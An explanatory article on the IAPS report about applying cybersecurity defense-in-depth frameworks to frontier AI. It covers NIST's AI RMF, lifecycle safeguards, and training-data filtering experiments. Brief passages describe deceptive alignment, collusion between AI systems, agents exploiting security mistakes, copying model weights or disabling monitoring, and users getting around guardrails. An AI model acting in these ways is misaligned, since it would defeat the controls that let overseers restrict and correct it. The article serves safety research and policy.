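# The IAPS defense-in-depth report: adapting cybersecurity frameworks to frontier AI risk

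## The report and its case for layered defenses

*Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks* is a report on how developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, can find gaps in their protections against accidents, attacks and misuse. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published it on 13 October 2023. Shaun Ee, the first author, wrote it with Joe O'Brien, Zoe Williams, Amanda El-Dakhakhni, Michael Aird and Alex Lintz. They wrote it for frontier AI developers and policymakers, and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in August 2024.

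The report is about defense-in-depth, the practice of using several layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. Ee and colleagues borrow three ways of checking a developer's defenses from cybersecurity. In the functional approach, a developer compares its work with a list of the kinds of activity that risk management requires, such as assigning responsibility or measuring risks. In the lifecycle approach, it assigns safety and security work to each phase of building and running a model. In the threat-based approach, it checks its defenses against a catalog of what attackers do. Ee and colleagues consider the three complementary but advise starting with the functional approach, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already published a detailed AI framework of that kind.

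### Origin

The report's starting point was footnote 19 of *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, an essay by Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He published it on 21 July 2021 on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In the footnote, he listed fields that already used defense-in-depth, from nuclear reactors and chemical plants to surgery and mining, and sketched 17 possible layers for high-stakes AI projects. Some were technical, such as secure hardware to protect a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). Many concerned people and institutions, such as background checks, whistleblowing policies, and procedures for choosing investors. The sixteenth was a set of tools for checking that everyone was using the first fifteen properly.

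Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group, took up the idea in a project called "Defense in Depth Against Catastrophic AI Failures". It asked the public to suggest further layers, however speculative. All seven of its examples match items in Muehlhauser's footnote, several almost word for word. The project covered near-term systems in settings such as power grids, autonomous weapons and cyber offense, and it counted a failure as catastrophic if it caused at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic loss.

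IAPS grew out of Rethink Priorities' AI Governance and Strategy Team, according to Rethink Priorities (2023), which listed the institute's launch among the year's main developments. The report's six authors had all belonged to that team or worked with it. Aird and El-Dakhakhni led the team, according to the podcast interview *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, in which Aird mentioned that colleagues were already compiling actions that AI labs could take to reduce risk. By June 2023, Ee, O'Brien and Williams made up the team's lab governance group, and Lintz was an affiliate. IAPS names Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor and answers to Rethink Priorities' board. It accepts no money from for-profit organizations.

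In their acknowledgments, Ee and colleagues thank Muehlhauser for suggesting the topic and sharing initial notes. Rethink Priorities had originally wanted a very long list of layers of defense, but the report is about how a developer can tell which layers it lacks.

### How layers protect

In January 1961, a US B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. In one of them, three of the four safety mechanisms failed, but the fourth held and the bomb did not explode. If its designers had relied only on the mechanisms that failed, there could have been a nuclear detonation.

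Safety researchers often picture layered defenses as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

Ee and colleagues argue that frontier AI shares three features with the fields that use defense-in-depth: failure has serious consequences, the systems are complex, and nobody can be certain how they will behave. To show how serious a failure could be, they cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who told the US Senate in 2023 that within three years models might be capable enough to help malicious actors develop bioweapons. To show how hard AI systems are to understand, they cite a 2016 experiment in which researchers showed graduate students an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but actually relied on snow in the background. Fewer than half of the students worked this out. Another classifier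 mistook a panda for a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint for a person to notice.

The nuclear industry has the most fully codified version of the idea. In 1996 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency set out five levels, which follow an accident as it gets worse. Conservative design and good construction come first, to prevent faults. Next come systems that detect and control abnormal operation, then safety features for the accidents that designers have planned for, then measures to limit severe accidents, and finally an emergency response outside the plant. Three principles govern how the layers should relate to one another:

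- **Independence.** No single event should defeat several layers. When one does, engineers call it a common-cause failure. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in 2011, a tsunami knocked out external power lines, emergency generators and several backup batteries. The operator could have waterproofed some of this equipment or moved it to higher ground.
- **Diversity.** Layers should differ in design, so that an undiscovered flaw in one is less likely to exist in the next. A plant might buy equipment from different manufacturers, or use both motor-driven and steam-powered pumps.
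- **Redundancy.** There should be backups.

Redundancy is the easiest of these to add and to overrate. Backups can fail together when they are exposed to the same hazard, as happened at Fukushima when the tsunami flooded several power sources.

### Why cybersecurity is the model

The report keeps these principles but advises against copying nuclear practice directly. Engineers can estimate how often reactor hardware will fail from how similar parts have behaved. Software failures tend to arise from the system as a whole, which makes their probability harder to assess and duplicate components less useful. Reactors also come in fairly few, well-understood designs, and their accidents usually follow a standard course from core meltdown to the release of radioactive material, whereas AI systems can fail in many more ways. Nuclear operators can also return a plant to a known safe state by shutting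 it down.

Cybersecurity has no such tidy scheme. Some practitioners divide security measures, or controls, into physical, technical and administrative ones. Others arrange them along an attacker's path from the edge of a network to the data at its center. A 2006 guide from Carnegie Mellon University used eight categories. Ee and colleagues see this variety as a reasonable response to three conditions that also hold for frontier AI.

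First, the systems keep changing. Cloud computing, personal devices and remote work made it less effective to guard a network's perimeter and pushed organizations toward "zero trust", in which no user or device is trusted just for being inside the network. AI has changed at least as fast. In 2016 the leading system was AlphaGo, which played a board game. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, a year later.

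The threats also change. When the report came out, researchers and vendors were disclosing about 20,000 new vulnerabilities in common software each year, and defenders had to decide which were urgent. AI researchers were also finding new classes of weakness, including ways to automatically generate strings of text that get a model past its guardrails.

Finally, defenders face determined adversaries, including some who are highly skilled and very many who are not. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers linked to Russia used a software provider's update process to infect 18,000 companies. In 2016, ordinary Twitter users without such expertise got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce highly offensive content within 24 hours.

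The third condition is the best reason to prefer cybersecurity as a model, but it also makes independence harder to achieve. Unlike a tsunami, an attacker deliberately looks for shared weak points such as the generators. In the SolarWinds attack, one trusted channel provided a way past the standard defenses of thousands of organizations.

The same conditions explain why the authors want more than one framework. A catalog of known attacks helps against attackers who reuse them but does little against new methods. Good governance, access controls and monitoring can limit the damage from risks nobody has seen yet, though they give less guidance on any particular attack.

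The authors think breadth has to come before depth. Defense-in-breadth means covering every relevant category of risk or activity. A company might guard its model weights with five separate measures and still have no plan for an incident after release. All three approaches are primarily ways to find such gaps. The developer then adds depth by deciding which categories matter most and putting several independent measures into each. The authors expect the appropriate cost to rise with a model's capabilities. For some future systems, they envision precautions close to those of national security agencies, such as air-gapping, which keeps computers off all outside networks.

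### How much independence matters

Much of the benefit depends on the layers being independent. Suppose a developer has three layers, each of which fails to stop 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of the time a common cause, such as a stolen administrator password, defeats all three layers, while each layer still fails 10% of the time overall. In the other 95% of cases, each layer fails independently with probability *q*, where 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, so *q* is about 0.053. The chance that all three fail is 0.05 + 0.95*q*³, or about 5%, which is fifty times the earlier figure. A tester who examined the layers one at a time would see the same 10% failure rate in both situations.

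If the layers fail independently, adding a fourth of the same quality cuts the joint failure rate tenfold, to 0.01%. With the common cause present, the rate stays close to 5%. Reducing the common cause from 5% to 1% brings the rate down to about 1.1% with only three layers. Even a common cause that occurs one time in a thousand roughly doubles the risk predicted by assuming independence. These inputs are invented, and nobody has good values for real AI safeguards. The example still shows that once layers share a serious weakness, removing it reduces risk more than adding another layer.

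In the EA Forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, Oscar Delaney (2025) argued that a capable adversary can create this situation deliberately by probing every layer and aiming at the weakest point of each. No number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will stop a state's hackers if they hold zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. One highly secure layer would work better. In the calculation, the attacker's skill is the common cause. The argument also applies to AI because the adversary may be a state or an AI system more capable than people. Extra layers also add complexity, which makes mistakes harder to spot and gives attackers more to attack.

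Delaney accepted that layering has benefits. A layer that attackers eventually get through may still delay them or raise the alarm, and spreading resources across layers avoids the diminishing returns of a single defense. Delaney would prefer to support a claim that a superintelligent system is safe with one strong argument whose steps are easy to check than with many fuzzy ones, but conceded that strong arguments are rare and may contain an unnoticed flaw.

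In the replies, Chris Leong compared weak layers to six children standing in a line in front of a tank. Another commenter, zeshen, objected to the framing because safety engineers use the Swiss cheese model to justify adding a second barrier even when the first is excellent, not to justify weaker barriers. Delaney answered that limited budgets force a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. Both are right, since zeshen was considering what to add to a good defense and Delaney was considering how to divide a fixed sum.

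The IAPS report is closer to zeshen's position. Under its standard, developers should not rely exclusively on any one layer, "no matter how robust", and the mechanisms in each category should keep working if others in it fail. Several weak, similar filters would not meet this standard. The report's practical advice is less substantial. For identifying risks, the authors suggest that several independent teams do the same work and that someone then attack the resulting analysis. This would catch many individual errors, but not an error that all the teams inherit from the same method or literature.

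*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether actual AI safety methods share weaknesses. It begins with two extreme cases. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, the ten techniques together fail ten times as often as a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

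They then compare seven alignment techniques, which are methods for training or designing AI systems so that they do not cause harm, against seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- developers' unwillingness or inability to bear the cost of safety
- extreme or sudden gains in capability
- deceptive alignment early in training, in which a model pretends to share human goals
- collusion between AI systems
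- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behavior such as writing insecure code spreads to other areas
- tasks on which judging the work is not much easier than doing it
- dangerous generalization, in which a model behaves well in training and differently elsewhere

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it fails (of 7) | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and the ratings steer the model | 5 | 0 |
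| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI evaluator applies written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| AI debate | Two systems argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions without pursuing goals | 1 | 2 |
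| Iterated amplification | A person splits up tasks for weaker AIs, then trains them on the combined result | 2 | 0 |

That makes 27 failures in 49 pairings, with 3 unclear. The total is uncertain because Dung and Mai's text and table disagree in places. In the text, they describe iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark neither as a failure. They also call capability growth a failure mode for Scientist AI in the text, but mark it as unclear in the table. Using the text's assessments would raise the count to 30.

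The overlaps are more informative than the total. The first three techniques in the table are easy to adopt and fit the usual way of training models, but they share five failure conditions, so a developer who used all three would still be exposed to those five. AI debate and representation engineering share only one, dangerous generalization, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining the two, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model. They also conclude that a technique that fails more often can be the better investment if it fails under different conditions from the rest.

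Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they based the marks on reasoning about each technique, not on experiments. The marks also do not measure how likely each failure is. The comparison leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance controls, which make up much of what the IAPS report covers. Dung and Mai consider these promising additions because they are so different from the techniques compared. Their results support the report's demand for independent and diverse defenses, and are evidence against trying to meet it with several variants of one training method.

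### Reception

The clearest sign of outside use is a citation in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The rubric is for grading the policies in which AI companies explain how they will keep catastrophic risks acceptable, and it has seven criteria, 21 indicators and grades from A to F. One indicator, "redundancies", concerns whether a company uses multiple, complementary methods to assess and reduce risk. In describing it, Alaga and colleagues cite the IAPS report and a 2004 article on software to support the statement that defense-in-depth is very common in cybersecurity. They do not discuss the report's three approaches. They also warn that measures to increase robustness may cost more than the reduction in risk is worth, which is similar to Delaney's concern about budgets.

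Ee and colleagues thank Jonas Schuett, second author of the rubric that cites the report, for critiques that made the report "more timely and relevant". They also thank Paul Scharre for offering to host a discussion of it at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. It is unclear from the acknowledgments whether the discussion took place.

Little published work criticizes the report directly. Delaney's work and a separate one by Dung and Mai cover defense-in-depth in general and do not discuss the IAPS proposals.

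## Choosing priorities and layering controls with the NIST framework

The functional approach is modeled on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), which was written for critical infrastructure and is now used by companies and governments worldwide. In 2023 it had five functions: knowing what is at risk (Identify), putting safeguards in place (Protect), noticing incidents (Detect), acting on them (Respond) and restoring what they damaged (Recover). Version 2.0 adds a sixth, Govern. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, treats governance as central to the other five.

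Organizations should perform all the functions continuously, rather than in sequence. Each function divides into categories of outcomes, such as asset management and risk assessment under Identify. Managers can also use the functions to get an overview of their security work. For instance, US civilian agencies' cybersecurity budget for 2022 allocated 38.5% to Protect and 3.1% to Recover. Protective hardware is expensive, so the gap does not prove that the agencies neglected recovery. IAPS warns against judging a function by its spending instead of its results.

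IAPS builds on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) because it already does for AI what the CSF does for cybersecurity. Congress ordered it in 2020, and NIST released it in January 2023 after 18 months of drafting and public comment. Its four functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories:

| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories | Example of a subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
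| Govern | Build a culture of risk management | 6 | 19 | 2.3: executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk |
| Map | Understand a system's context and identify its risks | 5 | 18 | 1.5: the organization determines and records its risk tolerances |
| Measure | Assess, analyze and track those risks | 4 | 22 | 2.7: the organization evaluates security and resilience |
| Manage | Prioritize the risks and act on them | 4 | 13 | 2.4: staff have the means and the duty to switch off a system that misbehaves |

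The Govern function applies to all of an organization's risk management. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) explains that an organization can apply the other three functions, Map, Measure and Manage, to a particular system or stage of development.

The subcategories describe outcomes without prescribing methods. This helps them stay relevant as the technology changes, but it also makes some of them easy to satisfy without reducing risk. A developer could meet Map 1.5 by recording a risk tolerance so high that no model would exceed it.

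### Step one: cover the whole framework

IAPS advises developers to begin by adopting the AI RMF, or something equally comprehensive, in full. A developer could list the 72 subcategories in a table and enter the person responsible for each, the measures in place and the evidence that they work, so that empty rows would show gaps. A company that thinks of safety mainly as model testing would fill in much of Measure quickly, but it might have nothing to enter for Govern 2.2 (risk training for staff and partners) or Govern 6.2 (contingency plans for failures in other companies' data or AI systems). Risk training isn't tied to a particular attack or stage of development, so a developer could overlook it when using the other two approaches.

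A full table can still mislead, because one red-teaming exercise, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, could fill the rows for risk measurement, safety and security. If the testers made a serious mistake, all three entries would be wrong. Recording which rows depend on the same people or tests would reveal the overlap before anyone counts them as separate layers.

### Step two: select priorities

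NIST does not rank the framework's 72 subcategories. It wrote the framework for organizations of every size and sector, and many subcategories concern matters such as privacy, fairness and environmental impact. Putting several controls under each one would be expensive, so a developer has to choose which ones to prioritize.

For this, IAPS relies on guidance from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at the University of California, Berkeley, which adapts the AI RMF to the most capable general-purpose models. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, give nine high-priority steps, which involve 11 of the 72 subcategories:

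- Review all the other steps when making go/no-go decisions (Manage 1.1).
- Take responsibility for the risks that the organization is well placed to assess and manage (Govern 2.1).
- Decide how much risk is too much, and set thresholds to match (Map 1.5).
- Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts (Map 1.1).
- Identify whether the model could lead to severe or catastrophic harm (Map 5.1).
- Use red teams and adversarial testing to find dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities (Measure 1.1).
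- Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet (Measure 1.1 and 3.2).
- Put risk-reducing controls in place throughout the model's life, such as independent audits and staged release (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).
- Report risk factors to people inside and outside the organization (Govern 4.2).

Barrett and colleagues call these the minimum expectations for anyone using their guidance. IAPS worked from a 2023 draft with the same nine steps. That draft made a developer responsible for risks about which it had substantially more information and capability than others in the supply chain. The newer version also makes a developer responsible wherever it knows enough to act constructively, or could learn enough. This makes it harder for developers to leave a problem to the companies that build products on their models.

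The other steps do little to constrain a developer without Map 1.5 and Manage 1.1. Under Map 1.5, the developer commits to a risk threshold, and under Manage 1.1, it compares the evidence with that threshold to make a go/no-go decision. NIST recommends safely stopping development and deployment of a system that presents catastrophic risks until those risks can be sufficiently managed. Barrett and colleagues apply go/no-go decisions to major investments and stages of development as well as to release. The earlier decisions matter because someone may steal a model or misuse it internally before it is ready for release.

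A developer might add depth by having a second committee approve each decision. This would help if the first committee were careless or under commercial pressure, but not if both committees read the same flawed test report. The second committee would need separate evidence to guard against that, for example from outside evaluators.

The CLTC list also omits Measure 2.7, where Barrett and colleagues put their guidance on protecting model weights. They point out elsewhere that a developer whose weights leak cannot shut down the systems that others build with them. Theft would therefore defeat several other controls, including staged release and shutdown, so a frontier developer has good reason to add Measure 2.7 to its priorities.

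### Step three: put independent controls under each priority

IAPS illustrates the last step with Map 1.1, which involves identifying uses and misuses. It names three techniques from a 2023 review by Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, then suggests using separate teams and an adversarial review. Suppose a developer is about to release a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision.

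**Scenario analysis** starts with a person and a goal, such as a criminal with modest skills who wants to extort money from a hospital. The developer's team writes down which tasks the AI agent could take over, what access it would need and where the attempt might fail. Testers can later turn these details into tests. The method is limited to situations the team can imagine.

**A risk taxonomy** lists types of harm, and the team looks for a use of the agent that fits each one. Barrett and colleagues' factors for severe harm include weapons misuse, manipulation of people, loss of control, and failures that occur in many places at once. From the last, the team might identify a danger that involves no criminal, such as the agent introducing the same subtle error into thousands of companies' software. The taxonomy adds a layer only if it comes from outside the team, because one compiled from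 the team's own scenarios would have the same gaps as those scenarios.

**The fishbone method** works backward from a bad outcome to its possible causes. The team writes the outcome at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish's skeleton and groups the causes along the bones under headings such as people, tools and oversight. If the outcome is "the agent takes a hospital's records offline", the causes might include an attacker, excessive permissions, or an administrator who approves every request out of habit.

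These techniques have different starting points, so one can reveal what another misses. They are much less independent if the same five people use all three. For example, if none of the five knows how a hospital runs its network, they may miss the same danger with each technique.

Separate teams can reduce this problem if they have different expertise, use different sources and compare their lists only at the end. The overlap between their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many misuses both teams missed, by a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 20 misuses and another finds 15, with 12 in common, so together they have found 23. If their searches were independent, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25, so about two remain undiscovered.

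Now suppose there are ten more misuses that involve industrial machinery, which neither team understands. The teams would produce the same lists and the same estimate of 25, but the true total would be 35. The calculation cannot account for misuses that both teams lack the knowledge to find. A third team with the same background would miss them too, but an industrial engineer might find them.

In the adversarial review, someone tries to show that the combined list is incomplete. A reviewer who can use the agent and knows how criminals work can search for misuses without starting from the list, while one who sees only the list will probably spend most of the time disputing its entries. Measure 1.3 already calls for assessors who were not the system's front-line developers.

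The list of risks can still be a common cause of failure, because testers design tests for the risks on it, executives set tolerances for them, and engineers build controls against them. A misuse missing from the list can therefore get past every later layer. Two of the CLTC priorities depend less on the list. Open-ended red-teaming under Measure 1.1 can uncover capabilities that nobody predicted, and Manage 2.3 requires procedures for responding to previously unknown risks. Where adequate controls do not exist, IAPS says developers may need to invest in creating them and delay deployment until they are ready.

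### What a catalog of controls adds

For some priorities, a developer might not know what controls are available. In cybersecurity, it could look in NIST Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53), which lists over 1,000 controls in 20 families, including access control, personnel security and incident response. One control in the access control family, AC-6 ("least privilege"), requires an organization to give users, and software acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. At an AI company, an engineer who maintains the chat interface would not have permission to copy the model's weights. An auditor could check this by comparing permissions with job duties, a much more definite test than whether the company has "evaluated security".

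IAPS argues that a similar catalog for frontier AI would help developers find possible measures and notice missing ones, and would help others compare companies. But the catalog would not ensure that the chosen controls are independent. A developer could restrict access, separate its networks and log all activity, yet let one administrator account control all three.

A catalog also does not show how an attacker would get around a control. If an intruder steals the password of someone authorized to work with the weights, AC-6 will not keep the intruder out. IAPS acknowledges this limit of the functional approach, since the AI RMF describes the developer's work and not the adversary's. The approach is also so general that it is hard to judge whether the defenses are sufficient for a particular scenario. IAPS therefore recommends combining it with the threat-based approach.

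### Progress toward agreed priorities

The report's first of seven recommendations was for NIST or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, to establish consensus on which AI RMF categories matter most for frontier developers. By December 2026 this was only partly done. The CLTC guidance gives developers a usable list, and its authors consulted companies, civil society and government. But CLTC is a university center, and NIST has not issued an equivalent list.

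NIST published a Generative AI Profile in July 2024. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the profile helps organizations identify risks specific to generative AI and proposes actions that fit their goals and priorities. It covers generative AI in general, and each organization still has to decide what matters most. Barrett and colleagues have since added actions from the profile to their guidance. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another AI RMF profile, this one for operators of critical infrastructure that use AI, not for developers of frontier models.

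NIST is also revising the AI RMF. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of the 11 CLTC priority subcategories mentions these subjects, so the list could remain largely unchanged. Govern 3.1 is more likely to change because it calls for diverse teams to inform decisions about risk. Its definition of diversity includes disciplines and expertise as well as demographics, and separate teams are useful for Map 1.1 because their expertise differs.

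CLTC's general guidance needs updating too. Barrett and colleagues hoped to revise it annually and listed AI agents among the subjects for future versions, but the January 2025 version appears to be the latest. CLTC instead published a separate 67-page profile for agents in February 2026, so the developer of a coding agent now has two profiles to reconcile. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the agent profile is based on the premise that guidance centered on models cannot adequately address systems that make decisions independently.

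### Progress toward a catalog

The second recommendation was for NIST or an industry body to develop a detailed catalog of controls for frontier AI safety and security. NIST has not produced one, though it has several narrower projects.

The most direct is a set of overlays that adapt SP 800-53 controls to particular kinds of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including security controls for AI developers. (NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI in January 2026, when it was still asking for comments on the overlays' structure and level of detail (NIST, 2026). The project page showed no finished overlay in October 2026.

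The overlays will protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Those goals cover stolen weights and corrupted training data, but not a paying customer who asks a model for help with a weapon. NIST has separate draft guidance on misuse of powerful models. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) raised the possibility of mapping SP 800-53 controls to that guidance, but in January 2026 NIST was still waiting for resources to do that work.

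NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* applies the CSF to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defense, and stopping attacks that use AI. It helps any organization adopting AI prioritize cybersecurity risks. NIST collected comments on a preliminary draft until 30 January 2026 and held working sessions in April and May. In November, NIST's page for the profile, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

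Developers can get more specific help with protecting model weights from outside government. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND, examined how to protect them from a range of attackers. According to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the RAND report defined several security levels, the highest being Security Level 5, and benchmarks for reaching them. A developer could use these levels and benchmarks to build up Measure 2.7, the subcategory missing from the CLTC priorities. They address the theft of weights, so they do not help with misuse by customers who have ordinary access.

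The closest that NIST has come to a catalog for frontier developers is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which it wrote with the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency. The ten voluntary practices are for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They refer to specific CSF outcomes and include concrete controls:

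- Apply least privilege to the agents themselves.
- Limit their network access to an approved list where possible, through a monitored gateway.
- Restrict channels through which they could copy model weights.
- Expect them to find and exploit security mistakes often.

One practice is to validate and secure the monitoring systems. This directly affects independence, because monitoring adds little protection if the agent can disable it.

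The document covers only incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. It excludes actions that an attacker causes by manipulating an agent with planted text, because the agencies count those actions as instructed. A developer could follow all ten practices and still have no control against a customer who uses the model to plan an attack.

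## Placing safeguards across development and checking company pledges for gaps

The functional approach lists the work a developer must do but gives little guidance on when to do it. The lifecycle approach adds the timing, and IAPS based it on two software frameworks. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, from the early 2000s, has five core phases: requirements, design, implementation, verification and release. Staff training comes before them and incident response after. The framework assumes that a team finishes one phase before starting the next, but many teams now release small changes continuously. DevSecOps (development, security and operations) suits these teams because it builds security into every development cycle. It is less prescriptive than Microsoft's framework, and in 2023 it had no single agreed version.

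### Six phases

IAPS adapted its phases for frontier AI from a model by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which NIST also uses:

1. **Plan scope and design architecture.** The developer records what the model is for and what it should be able to do, assesses its likely impact, and sets safety requirements for later go/no-go decisions. Outside experts review the safety plan.
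2. **Collect and process data.** The developer filters out harmful material and checks that nobody has tampered with the rest.
3. **Train and align model.** Training takes place on a secure computing cluster, with limited access to the weights. The developer then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) to behave well.
4. **Evaluate, iterate and mitigate.** Testers inside and outside the company try to elicit harmful behavior in a safe environment. If the developer cannot fix a serious problem, it delays the model or works with others on countermeasures.
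5. **Staged deployment.** Trusted users get the model first. The developer assesses the risks before each significant expansion and is willing to cancel the release.
6. **Operate and monitor.** The developer watches for misuse, anomalies and wider effects on society, and restricts access if necessary.

The approach is poorly suited to work that belongs to no single phase, such as cybersecurity, protection against insiders, and most of the AI RMF's Govern function. A company could place safeguards in all six phases without making any executive responsible for risk. Because the phases center on the developer's own activities, the approach can also overlook what others do with the model. For example, outside programmers quickly began building autonomous agents on top of GPT-4 after OpenAI released it.

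### The case for shifting left

In 2023, most proposals for AI safety focused on testing models and fixing the problems found. IAPS expected this approach to become harder as models grew more complex, and recommended a "shift left", moving safety and security work to earlier phases of development. Early fixes are usually cheaper because fewer components depend on the faulty part. Some attacks also happen early, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training data to change a model's behavior.

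A further reason for early safeguards, particular to AI, is that developers find it very hard to remove dangerous knowledge once a model has learned it. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users may find a way around the refusals. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data may leave less for those refusals to block. IAPS acknowledged that this is not foolproof, because a model may work out harmful answers from harmless data.

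### Evidence from filtered training data

The Chinese AI company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so removing the material canceled about a sixth of the improvement.

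Two things probably kept the effect small. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the filtering began after the model had already learned some hacking. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to improve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit a harmful skill so closely tied to a useful one, and gives hacking and cyber defense as its example.

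Filtering did much better in a controlled experiment on biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of the same design from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model trained on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, the researchers removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. These made up 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept many of them, so only 4.96% of documents were removed in that stage. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

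The filtered models performed at about chance when O'Brien and colleagues scored each possible answer to a biothreat question separately. The models showed no apparent loss of general knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred.

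The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, and they did well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a second technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, largely prevented this, so the two defenses covered different weaknesses. But no combination of them withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Testing each attack separately would therefore make the layers seem more independent than they were.

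These were small models, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Kimi K3 has roughly 400 times as many parameters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides some evidence that filtering works better on larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering out individual tokens and filtering out whole documents both became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, the token-filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The document-filtered model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth.

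Shifting left therefore has good experimental support for knowledge that a developer can separate from the rest, but the case is weaker for skills such as hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviors.

### The July 2023 commitments

IAPS used the functional and lifecycle approaches to look for gaps in a set of voluntary commitments that seven companies made in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. IAPS left out the last, on using AI to address society's greatest challenges, because it does not clearly address risks from AI. It matched the other seven to AI RMF subcategories and to its six phases:

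| Commitment | AI RMF subcategories | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Test models internally and externally | Govern 2.1; Map 2.3 and 4.1; Measure 1.1, 1.3, 2.3 and 2.7 | Evaluate, iterate and mitigate |
| Share information on safety practices and attempts to get around safeguards | Govern 4.2, 4.3, 5.1 and 5.2 | Several |
| Protect model weights from hackers and insiders | None | Several |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities | Measure 3.1 and 3.3 | Operate and monitor |
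| Help users identify AI-generated content | Govern 4.2; Measure 2.9; Manage 3.2 | Evaluate, iterate and mitigate |
| Report publicly on capabilities and limitations | Govern 4.2 and 4.3; Map 2.1, 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2 | Staged deployment |
| Research societal risks | Govern 4.2; Map 4.1, 5.1 and 5.2 | Plan scope and design architecture |

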